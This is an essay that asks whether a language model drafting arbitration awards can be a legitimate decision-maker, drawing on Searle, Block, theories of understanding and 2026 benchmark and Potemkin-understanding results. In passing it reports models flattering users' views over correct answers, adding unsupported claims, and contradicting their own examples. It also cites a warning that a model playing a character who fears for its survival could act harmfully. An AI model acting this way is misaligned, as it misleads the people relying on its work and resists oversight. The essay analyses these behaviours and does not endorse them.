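# Can a language model that simulates expertise be a legitimate decision-maker?

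## The question and the terms it turns on

A language model is a computer system trained to continue text and, usually, trained further to answer questions and reason in steps. Doctors, lawyers and officials now use language models to draft diagnoses, legal awards and administrative decisions that read as if an expert had written them. Philosophers and computer scientists dispute whether the models understand any of what they write. The question of whether a language model could be a legitimate decision-maker involves both that dispute and a much older one about what entitles anybody to decide things for other people. Legitimacy here means that entitlement. A decision-maker can lack it even if its decisions are accurate or people obey them.

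In this invented case, a contractor claims $40,000 for extra work on a building, which the owner ordered orally. Under the contract, the owner owes nothing for extra work without a written change order, a signed document that alters the scope or price of the job, and none exists. The two sides have agreed to arbitration, in which a private person they accept as judge issues a binding decision called an award. A language model processes the contract, the invoices and both sides' written statements and drafts a reasoned award. The draft covers the facts, the clause on change orders and the contractor's argument that the owner asked for the work, then rejects the claim. A human arbitrator signs it, and the contractor gets nothing.

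### How a language model writes an award

Developers trained the model on text rather than writing rules about change orders into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build such systems. They first collect an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, predicts each token from the ones before it. When a prediction is poor, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units to make the right token more probable. This stage, called pre-training, runs for weeks or months over billions or trillions of examples. By the end, the network has learned spelling, grammar, many facts, and the usual layout of a legal decision.

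The result is a calculation that turns any stretch of text into a set of probabilities for what comes next. Suppose the draft award has reached the words "The claim for additional payment is". The model might give "denied" a probability of 70%, "dismissed" 15%, "granted" 5%, and other words the remaining 10% (these figures are invented too). The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. It can always take the most probable token, but more often it draws at random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same file can produce differently worded awards and occasionally a different outcome. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) borrow an example from Murray Shanahan. When a user asks who first walked on the Moon, the model returns Neil Armstrong because that is the most likely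 continuation given its training text, without consulting a record of the Moon landing.

After pre-training, a model only continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Further training gets it to answer. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes the usual steps. Developers first train the model on worked solutions written by people. Then people rank the model's answers, a second network learns to predict those rankings, and the developers adjust the model until its answers score well with the second network. This second step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards what raters prefer. Raters tend to prefer sound answers, but they also like confident and agreeable ones, and Floridi and colleagues point out that users often choose a convincing reply that flatters their own view over a correct one.

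For some tasks, such as sums or code, a program can check the result, and developers can reward the model for being right. Kempt and Lavie describe this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as particularly powerful in mathematics and coding. A program can't check in this way whether an arbitrator should reject a $40,000 claim.

The newest addition is the chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next step, so it can break up a problem, try an approach and abandon it. Kempt and Lavie cite a mathematical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that a model working this way can solve a strictly larger class of problems than the same kind of model answering directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the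 morning light that lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and gave a justification for every line. A model with written reasoning considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle and, after some somewhat confused reasoning, reached the correct answer, the coffee bean.

Products for professionals combine the model with other software. A legal system may search a database of cases and add the results to the model's prompt. Although the text the model continues then contains the actual precedents, the model still generates the award one token at a time.

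### What current models can do

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models scored above 90% on undergraduate-level exams in subjects from chemistry to law by the end of 2025. They also diagnosed patients more accurately than physicians did in some simulated settings but, according to the report, were too unreliable and inconsistent for clinical use. Scores are much lower on the tests of late 2026, which require whole pieces of professional work instead of answers to short exam questions.

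In November 2026, OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* reported results for a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that the company had configured for lawyers. On 120 legal assignments from 24 areas of law, the system earned full credit on 20.8%, the highest score in the comparison. To earn full credit, an answer must meet every requirement and make no material claim that the source documents fail to support. On 208 legal research questions, the same system earned full credit on 53.8% and received 90.9% of the available points, so it gets most of the required points but still falls short somewhere on nearly half the questions. Material fabrications have become rare, at 0.03 per assignment, or three to four across the whole set. OpenAI selected these figures, although outside firms, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, ran the tests.

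Results in finance look similar. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's own finding that the general model answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five independent attempts. Scores were lower in an outside test by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. The best model, again GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 19.3% on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. That figure doesn't estimate how much ordinary professional work a model can do, because the researchers picked fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, mark the legal and financial tasks pass or fail, and note that safety filters lower some models' scores.

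The legal assignments that OpenAI describes are research questions, lease reviews and outlines for questioning witnesses, all of which are an adviser's work. None of them involves a model deciding between two parties and binding the loser to its decision.

### Four questions about one document

Someone might object to the draft award in the contractor's case for several reasons. The simplest is that the award is wrong, which depends on the contract, the law and the facts. If the owner had earlier agreed to drop the requirement of written orders, a draft that overlooked this agreement would be wrong even if it was well written.

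A different complaint is that the system does not understand what it has produced. Understanding means grasping how the parts of a subject depend on one another, well enough to explain, apply and extend what one knows. Here that would include seeing why builders and owners insist on written orders, and so which changes in the facts would matter to the claim. A system simulates understanding if it produces what someone who understands would produce but lacks what understanding requires. Accounts differ on what that is, so the same draft may show simulated understanding on one account and genuine understanding on another.

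Another question is whether anyone should believe the draft. Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority if it is so much better placed than you to judge a subject that you have reason to defer to it in what you believe. A further question is whether the draft may settle the matter. That requires practical authority, which is the standing to decide what others must do or accept.

People confuse understanding, credibility and authority because a good human arbitrator usually has all three. But someone can have some of these without the rest. A retired judge who reviews the file as a favor to the contractor may understand it better than anyone and fully deserve to be believed, but her opinion doesn't change the contractor's rights. If the appointed arbitrator misreads the clause, the award will still ordinarily bind the contractor.

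Correctness also differs from understanding, though less obviously. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) discusses models that researchers use to account for human choices. It distinguishes predicting a choice, writing a coherent rationale for it, and explaining what produced it. Success at either of the first two does not justify crediting a model with the third. The same caution applies to the award. A model might accurately predict how arbitrators treat missing change orders and write reasons that any of them would willingly sign, even if those reasons did not lead to the result.

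Advice gives someone a reason to believe or do something and leaves the decision to them. A decision settles what will be done or what someone is entitled to. The same text can be either. In the invented case, the model's pages reach the arbitrator as advice and become a decision when the arbitrator signs them. If the contractor's lawyer had run the file through the model before bringing the claim, the same pages would have been advice, a forecast of defeat that the contractor was free to ignore. According to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), the American Arbitration Association's AI reasoning drafts awards for a human arbitrator to revise and issue, and the association planned to use the same reasoning in a simulator whose results bind nobody.

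Developers of legal models generally offer them for advice, not decisions. Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* reports OpenAI's position that the model is meant to support lawyers, not replace their professional judgment. In other fields, the line between advising and deciding is less clear. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that Google and Microsoft have both released models that make routing and compliance decisions for a fraction of a cent. A person could hardly review each decision at that price.

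### The argument in four premises

One common position on machine-written decisions joins an objection to a remedy. Stripped down, it runs:

1. A legitimate decision must rest on a grasp of the reasons for it.
2. A language model only emulates that grasp.
3. So a language model's output has no authority of its own.
4. A human reviewer who takes responsibility for the output supplies what is missing.

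Premise 1 is true only if grasping the reasons is necessary, not merely useful, and only if the decision-maker is the one who must grasp them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) ties legitimacy in part to whether the people subject to a power receive reasons that they can understand and evaluate. A clear letter to the contractor could meet that requirement whatever had written it, and where individual explanations are not feasible, the paper accepts substitutes such as published principles and a channel for contesting the outcome. Premise 1 needs a requirement that applies to the arbitrator, and *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to providing one. On its account, natural justice entitles a party to a hearing before someone open to persuasion, but the decision must still be an exercise of the decision-maker's own judgment. If judgment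 in this sense includes grasping reasons, the premise has some basis in legal practice. Its defender would also have to say how much grasp is enough, because officials apply many rules whose purpose they could not explain.

Premise 2 needs a standard of understanding that people meet and language models fail, and evidence that the models do fail it. The best-known earlier argument of this kind is John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without knowing the language. Floridi and colleagues similarly argue that current models produce text with the phrasing and structure of an explanation without understanding what an explanation is. They base this on how models generate text and on cases where a small change to a familiar problem makes a model fail. Kempt and Lavie agree that models lack understanding but think that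 working through a problem step by step can be reasoning even when it is pure imitation. Someone persuaded by them could accept that models lack understanding and still object to the word "only". The premise must also be true of the model that drafted the award, and several of the failures that Floridi and colleagues cite come from GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old.

How much premise 3 covers depends on what "authority" means. If it means the standing to make a legitimate decision, the conclusion follows from premises 1 and 2. If it also means being worth deferring to about what to believe, the argument needs another premise, that no one has reason to defer to a source on a subject it doesn't understand. The words "of its own" also matter, because a human arbitrator's power over the contractor comes from an agreement between the parties, and two parties could in principle agree to accept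 whatever a model produced. A defender of premise 3 therefore has to name something an arbitrator brings to such an agreement that a model cannot.

Premise 4 introduces the human reviewer, a person who checks a model's output, can change it, and approves it in their own name. That approval makes the reviewer answerable, meaning that the contractor can properly ask them to justify the award and is owed a reply. But premise 2 concerns a missing grasp of reasons, and a person can answer for a document without having grasped the reasons for it. An arbitrator who worked through the contract and independently reached the same result as the model would issue the same award as one who skimmed the draft, found it persuasive and signed. So either taking responsibility must include grasping the reasons, or it must be able to substitute for grasping them.

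In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, published in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, the lawyer Omer Er favors the more demanding reading, in which the human actively edits and validates the draft rather than passively endorsing it. This requires a reviewer who notices when a fluent draft is wrong, despite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. For example, a reviewer who checked only that every line of the riddle had an explanation would have approved the sugar cube.

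## What simulated and genuine understanding mean

Emulation is a shortcoming for some things but not others, although the premise that a language model only emulates a grasp of reasons assumes that it is one. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, but if a computer simulates an accountant adding up a contractor's invoices, it produces the real total, which the contractor can put in his claim.

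In 1985, the philosopher John Haugeland illustrated the difference with two kinds of stone. A simulated diamond, such as a piece of cut glass, only looks like a diamond. A synthetic diamond is a real diamond made in a factory, with the same carbon crystal as a mined stone. Daniel Dennett had earlier compared wine with vodka. A chemically perfect copy of a Château Latour is a fake because real Latour has to come from one estate, but vodka is genuine no matter who distills it.

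Understanding could resemble any of these. If it is a matter of what someone can do with a subject, as adding is a matter of getting sums right, then a good enough simulation of understanding is understanding. If it depends on what goes on inside, as being a diamond depends on the crystal, a system could give perfect answers and still lack it. And if it depends on history, as with Latour, a model might lack it solely because of how it acquired its competence.

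Even whether a computer really calculates a sum is open to dispute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes weak AI as the view that a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation, just as its understanding is. The contractor has little reason to care, since the total is right either way. He may have more reason to care how an arbitrator reached an award.

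### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that we have no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated fire to burn down the neighborhood. He was arguing against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands and that the program explains how people understand. He had in mind software that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served a burned one and storms out without paying. People can infer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it held information about what usually happens in restaurants.

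In the thought experiment, Searle takes the computer's place. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, which they call a script, a story and questions. They also give him rules in English, which they call a program, for matching the symbols by their shapes and choosing which symbols to hand back. They call the symbols he hands back answers, but he doesn't know any of these names. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and to a reader outside the room both sets of answers are equally good. But he understands only the English stories and has no idea that the Chinese ones mention a hamburger.

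Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. In his Chinese room thought experiment, he has the inputs, the outputs and the program but understands no Chinese, so a computer with only these understands none either. The program's rules operate on the shapes of symbols, and a symbol's shape doesn't determine its meaning. When critics pointed out that understanding comes in degrees, Searle agreed. He understands French less well than English and German less well than French, but he says the computer's understanding is zero.

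Searle concludes only that running the right program is not enough for a device to understand. He thinks machines can think, because he regards brains as machines, and he allows that an artificial device made of other materials might understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, holds that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by having the man memorize everything and do the work in his head. The system now contains nothing outside the man, and he still understands no Chinese. A defender can say that the memorized program forms a separate subsystem, which understands Chinese although the man doesn't. Searle replies that the man's English subsystem knows the stories are about restaurants,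 while the supposed Chinese subsystem has only rules for which symbol follows which. He adds that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

The comparison with the stomach is weak, because no stomach answers questions about a story. The argument from memorization also has a gap. Searle reasons that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him can, but parts often have properties that the whole lacks. A heavy car can have a light engine, for example. To rule out a subsystem that understands, Searle also needs to claim that matching shapes by rule never amounts to understanding, however elaborate the rules are. His opponents deny this, though many readers find it obvious when they picture a man with a rulebook.

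According to the robot reply, if the computer sat inside a robot with a camera and moving limbs, its symbols would have some connection to hamburgers, which they lack in the room. Searle answers that anyone who adds a robot to the program has already conceded his main point, that the program alone is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. He gives a similar answer to the proposal to simulate a Chinese speaker's brain, imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes whose connections match those between the neurons.

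Another objection is that our only evidence that other people understand is how they behave, so a computer that behaves equally well deserves equal credit. Searle replies that he is asking what he attributes to people when he says they understand, not how he knows they do. That is a fair answer in a dispute about what understanding is, but it is less helpful to an arbitration association choosing between candidates, because the association can't observe any candidate's understanding from the inside.

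### Block's lookup table

The Chinese room argument relies on what Searle would notice from inside the room, but Ned Block's 1981 argument doesn't. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* starts from the most careful behavioral definition of intelligence Block can construct: the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, whatever they may be. Because the definition covers every possible series of remarks, a program can't meet it just by fooling gullible judges. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A program like that fails Block's definition as soon as someone tests its limits.

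He then describes a machine that meets the definition. English has a finite number of words, and a person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. A very large, well-funded team lists every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores the list in the machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the person types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth. Its replies are always sensible, but Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster, because anything clever it prints, such as a pun, was thought of by someone on the team.

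Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. His other example is Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other. We stop admiring his play when we learn how he did it, even though the moves are the same. Block rules out only one kind of process, so he would still call Martians intelligent if they turned out to think by quite different means from ours.

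One objection is that by this standard the intelligence of any program belongs to its programmers. Block answers that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, much as children have theirs, whatever their parents did to produce it. He admits he can't say exactly what richness of processing the machine in his thought experiment lacks.

A language model isn't a lookup table of this sort, because nobody could build one large enough. Even if the person had only ten possible remarks at each of 100 turns, the table would need 10^100 branches, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Any real system that handles new conversations well must therefore work out its replies from something far more compact. Whether that counts as understanding depends on the features and circuits inside the model. Block's argument makes those relevant,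 whereas for Searle no discovery about the program could be enough. Still, a model can resemble Jones on a particular occasion. If its training text included a published award on nearly identical facts, a well-reasoned draft in the contractor's case might be good only because the arbitrator who wrote that award reasoned well.

### Four accounts of what understanding requires

Searle and Block say more about what isn't enough for understanding than about what is. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have proposed fuller accounts, mostly with humans in mind.

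Alison Hills's "Understanding Why" (2016) treats understanding why as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a claim fails can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons, and can do the same in similar cases. A trainee who has memorized that oral orders don't count knows that the contractor loses. To understand why, she would also have to be able to say what changes if the owner confirmed the order by email, or if the contract required writing only for work above $50,000. Anyone can test a language model on such variations, and Hills's account leaves open that a model could pass, though it would have to do so dependably. A model that defines a change order correctly and then misapplies the idea has what researchers call Potemkin understanding.

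Jonathan Kvanvig and Stephen Grimm emphasize grasping connections. For Kvanvig, to understand a subject is to grasp how pieces of information about it explain and support one another. Grimm stresses dependence, meaning how one thing would differ if another did. An arbitrator with this kind of grasp sees that written change orders protect owners from surprise bills and builders from later denials, and that an owner who has repeatedly paid for oral orders has weakened the case for insisting on written ones. In practice, a person with this grasp also has the abilities Hills describes, but one can exist without the other. Block's machine, with a suitable list, would answer every follow-up question about change orders from a separate entry. One could argue that the machine understands if understanding requires only abilities, but it doesn't if understanding is a grasp of connections, because nothing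 in the machine links one answer to another.

A third kind of account concerns how words connect to things. Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990 and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each definition leads to more symbols. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), Floridi, Jia and Tohmé distinguish three ways people ground their words. People perceive and handle things, receive information from the world through reliable causal channels, and belong to communities where speakers have to justify what they say.

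In law, the practice of giving and answering for reasons probably matters more than sight or touch. An arbitrator who has spent time on building sites knows what the extra work involved, but arbitrators without that experience also decide building cases competently. A change order exists because people sign documents and hold one another to them, so a person can learn most of what there is to know about it by reading.

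David Bourget argues in "The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding" (2017) that to grasp something is to have a conscious experience of it. Most people have repeated a fact for years before feeling it sink in. On his view, the arbitrator grasps why the clause defeats the claim when she consciously sees it, and a system with no experience grasps nothing, however well it explains the clause. This account has difficulty with experts, who do much of their work without any such experience. An arbitrator who has handled hundreds of change orders may apply the rule correctly while thinking about something else, and most people would still say that she understands it. A defender can answer that she had the experience once and could have it again.

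Searle links understanding closely to consciousness, but one can reject that link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that someone who does so can hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness, and that a robot might be conscious without understanding language.

So the same system can meet one account's standard for understanding and fail another's. A model that handles every variation on the contractor's case meets Hills's standard. Whether it meets Kvanvig's and Grimm's depends on how it reaches its answers. A model that learned only from text has never seen a building, and there is no agreed test for whether it experiences anything. But perception and experience are not enough for understanding, since a dog on the building site perceives the walls and very probably has experiences without understanding change orders.

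Calling the draft award "merely simulated" could therefore mean that the model fails on unfamiliar facts, that its answers are inconsistent with one another, that its words are connected to the world only secondhand, or that it has no conscious experience. The contractor has a clear grievance if the model can't tell which facts would have changed the result, because his case might have included one of them. It is much harder to say what he loses if the model can tell but has no conscious experience.

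### Different processes, similar answers

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) divide judgment into seven stages and argue that people and models differ at every stage. They call these differences fault lines. The last column of the table applies each fault line to the contractor's case.

| Fault line | The difference they claim | An example in the arbitration |
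|---|---|---|
| Grounding | People start from perception and a social setting, models from text | The arbitrator sees a witness hesitate, while the model gets a transcript |
| Parsing | People take in a situation, while software cuts text into tokens | The arbitrator sees a builder and a client who have fallen out |
| Experience | People use lived memory and a basic sense of objects and minds, models use statistical associations | The arbitrator remembers sites where owners changed plans in conversation |
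| Motivation | People have goals and emotions, models have none | The arbitrator wants to get the case right |
| Causality | People reason about causes, models rely on correlations | The arbitrator asks whether the owner's request caused the extra cost |
| Metacognition | People notice doubt and can hold back, models must produce something | The arbitrator asks for another document before deciding |
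| Value | People have a stake in their judgments, models only predict text | The arbitrator has to live with the award |

They call the result Epistemia, a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation. Someone who reads the model's answer feels that they know something without having judged it. On their account, this happens even when the answer is correct, so better accuracy wouldn't prevent it.

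Much of their case rests on a mathematical description of how models write. Each token is a point on a graph, the probabilities are the links between points, and an answer is a random walk through the graph. They infer that the system has no representation of truth or meaning, only denser and thinner regions of probability. The description is accurate for the model's output, but it doesn't cover how the network calculates each probability. One could also describe an arbitrator's speech as a sequence of words with certain probabilities, but that wouldn't show whether she understood the contract.

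Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that larger models get better at estimating what text is likely, and that nothing in this process aims at truth. This is a serious point about pre-training. It applies less to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but that method doesn't cover the contractor's case, so their reply still mostly holds there.

Some of the fault lines also look different when the judgment is a legal one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues admire human judgment partly because it expresses who someone is and what they care about, but parties to an arbitration generally want less of that. They could reply that an impartial arbitrator still has to care about getting the case right. The fault line would then concern only that motive, and they would need to explain what it adds to a careful procedure. On metacognition, they argue that a model that writes "I'm not sure" has only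 produced a phrase, with no internal signal of doubt behind it. But a model can decline to answer, and researchers can measure whether it declines more often when it would have been wrong.

Kempt and Lavie credit language models with reasoning but not with understanding. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they hold that this can be purely a matter of behavior. In their view, a model that finds and corrects a mistake in its own output has learned something from that output, so the popular description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which recombine words they have picked up, no longer fits.

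The objection they discuss at greatest length comes from Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who distinguish computation from causal reasoning. People hold theories about how the world works, and a theory can tell them that something is impossible even when the data look favorable. A model has only the data, so it can confuse two cases that read alike but have different causes. In the contractor's case, the owner might have asked for extra work or asked the contractor to redo defective work. Either way, the file would mention an oral request and an unpaid invoice.

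Kempt and Lavie reply that the comparison is unfair to the models because few people reason like Aristotle or Newton. Most of the time, people rely on experience and shortcuts whose principles they couldn't state, and children learn to reason largely by copying others. This is a persuasive defense of the word "reasoning", but a weaker defense of using a model to draft awards. Parties pay an arbitrator to reason better than most people usually do, and Kempt and Lavie themselves call simulated reasoning brittle and prone to errors of common sense.

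Their definition also has trouble excluding Block's machine, which solves problems as well as anyone could wish. The natural way to exclude it is to say that the capacity isn't its own, but the machine's behavior doesn't reveal whose capacity it is. So Kempt and Lavie need some fact about how models produce their answers. Their candidate is that a reasoning model writes intermediate steps that nobody composed in advance and then builds on them.

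### Borrowed meaning

Floridi and colleagues also ask whether a model's capacity is its own, and answer that it isn't. They compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. In one, a person consults reliable texts and interprets them. In the other, a model turns a prompt into a string of tokens, which a person then interprets. For a given situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from the texts, and P_AI(h) the set that a reader takes from the model's output. The output is sound if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), meaning that the model adds no claim the texts don't support. In the contractor's case, the condition fails if the file shows an oral request and no written order, but the draft adds that the contractor admitted he needed a written order. Floridi and colleagues call any such failure a hallucination.

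The condition tests whether an answer is supported, not whether it is true. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a customer service chatbot at Klarna, a payments company, that correctly answered a question about programming. They count this as a failure because nothing in the company's service information supported the answer. A helpful human employee might have done the same, so a failure of this kind doesn't show that a speaker lacks understanding. Nor would a perfect record show that a model has it. Their argument about grounding rests instead on experience, which their diagram shows as an arrow from people to the world. The model's route has no such arrow. A model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, but Floridi and colleagues deny that this amounts to learning that Paris is the capital. In their view, models get around the grounding problem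 without solving it, by using text written by people who had already connected the words to things.

Floridi and colleagues consider several objections. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning comes from the relations among a system's internal states, and that models have such relations. Floridi and colleagues reply that in people those relations rest on experience and social practice. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that training on human feedback can give a model's internal states the function of tracking things in the world. Floridi and colleagues reply that any such tracking still passes through material that people produced.

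People, like language models, get most of their knowledge from material that other people produced. Floridi and colleagues allow that someone can know about Paris from reliable documents alone, so secondhand information can't be the defect in itself. The difference has to be that a human reader has firsthand contact with something and builds the rest on it. Floridi and colleagues hold that a camera or a robot's arm wouldn't give a model this contact, because these supply only more representations, such as image files. Human eyes also turn light into signals, so the objection has to be that people experience what they see and robots don't. This turns the argument from grounding into an argument about consciousness, which nobody can test for.

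Floridi and colleagues' argument is stronger on social grounding. Reto Gubelmann holds that models already take part in practices governed by norms, since training corrects them when they use words badly. Floridi and colleagues answer that a model adjusts its parameters when corrected but can't accept or reject the correction as a reason, and that it commits itself to nothing when it produces a sentence. On their view, the people who use models within these practices carry the commitments. If this is right, the draft award lacks a commitment to its claims, which a human arbitrator could add by signing it.

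### Playing an arbitrator

In "Role play with large language models" (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds instead describe a chatbot as playing a character, and they attribute its apparent beliefs and intentions to that character. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A model says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. When the player gives up, the model names something that fits its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. The model never settled on one object, as a person playing honestly would have done at the start.

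A natural objection is that playing a part can amount to doing the thing. An actor who plays a chess champion and beats a grandmaster unaided has played excellent chess. Shanahan and his co-authors warn that role play can have real effects, and that a model playing a character who fears for its survival could do as much harm as a person who really had that fear. Their claim is about what we should attribute to the model, and whether a performance counts as the real thing seems to depend on the act. Adding up invoices or finding the relevant clause requires only a correct performance, whereas having an object in mind requires something that stays fixed throughout the conversation.

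Deciding a case seems similar to having an object in mind. The draft award might include the sentence "I have considered the contractor's argument and am not persuaded." If a human arbitrator wrote that, the contractor could ask her the following week why she was not persuaded, and she could answer from the view she had formed. If he asked a new session of the model, with the case file but without the draft, it might give a different reason or decide in his favor.

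## What a model's answers show about its understanding

A contractor whose arbitration award was drafted by a model can't look inside the model, any more than he could look inside a human arbitrator, so he can only judge either one's understanding by asking questions. Bar examiners do the same, and a person who passes their exam has given good evidence of understanding contract law. Whether a pass is equally good evidence for a model depends on the ways in which a candidate, human or model, could be wrong.

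### Why exams work on people

In practice, a teacher needs only a definition and one or two examples to tell whether a student understands what a haiku is. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works because human misunderstandings are few and follow patterns. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

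In the formal definition, X is the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1}, which gives a text 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts such that if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*. A person who judges every text in S correctly therefore has the correct interpretation of the concept.

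Suppose people hold only three views about haiku: the correct one, the view that the syllable pattern is 5-8-5, and the view that any three-line poem qualifies. A teacher can then check a student's understanding with one question, by showing the student a 5-8-5 poem and asking whether it is a haiku. Only a student with the correct view will say no. But a model might apply the correct rule and also accept any poem that mentions a frog. It would pass unless the test poem mentioned a frog, and no teacher would think to test for that mistake because no person makes it.

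A model in this position has Potemkin understanding, a name that Mancoridis and colleagues take from the fake villages of the Potemkin legend. By their definition, f(x) = f*(x) for every x in the keystone set S, but f ≠ f*. Any text on which the two functions differ is a potemkin. It follows that an exam designed for people is a valid test of models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models might have, is the same as F_h. (It would be enough for F_l to lie inside F_h, because questions that rule out every human mistake also rule out any selection of them.)

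A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions drawn in the same way. An arbitration association could therefore test a model on a random sample of 300 past building disputes whose correct outcomes it knew. If the model got them all right, the association could be about 95% confident that the model's error rate on such disputes was below 1%. It would know much less about how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of dispute. A person with the same record would have earned some trust with unfamiliar disputes too, because people who get 300 building disputes right have generally understood something that also applies to other kinds.

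### Defining a concept and using it

To test whether models have Potemkin understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each one and treated a correct definition as the keystone. They then set three kinds of task: classification, generation and editing. In classification, the model had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the examples for game theory, and for the biases, psychologists labeled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In generation, the model had to write an instance that met certain constraints. In editing, it had to change an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, such as by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

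The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. On concepts they had defined correctly, they classified about 27% of the examples wrongly and failed 40% of the time at both generation and editing. The paper calls these failure rates potemkin rates. It reports the classification rate as 0.55 because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that 1 would stand for pure guessing, which gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong.

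"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" gives an example involving the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained the scheme clearly and correctly. When asked for text that followed the scheme, it produced words that don't rhyme, and when asked whether those words rhymed, it answered that they didn't. In the paper's formal terms, the definition is the keystone, and GPT-4o got it right. By offering its text as ABAB, it in effect gave a 1 to something that gets a 0 under f*, the correct interpretation. When it checked the same text, it gave it a 0. The definition of Potemkin understanding assumes that a model has one interpretation, f, but GPT-4o seems to have had one for writing and another for checking.

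A separate test measures how often this happens. Nine models, the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, each wrote five true and five false examples of every concept. In a new session, the researchers showed each model its own examples and asked whether each was an instance of the concept. The incoherence score is the share of answers that contradicted the model's original label, doubled again so that 1 means guessing. Scores averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini (0.02 in the paper's text) to 0.64 for GPT-4o. The table converts the doubled scores back to percentages for the seven models that took all the tests.

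| Model | Misclassified an example | Failed to write one | Failed to edit one | Contradicted its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |

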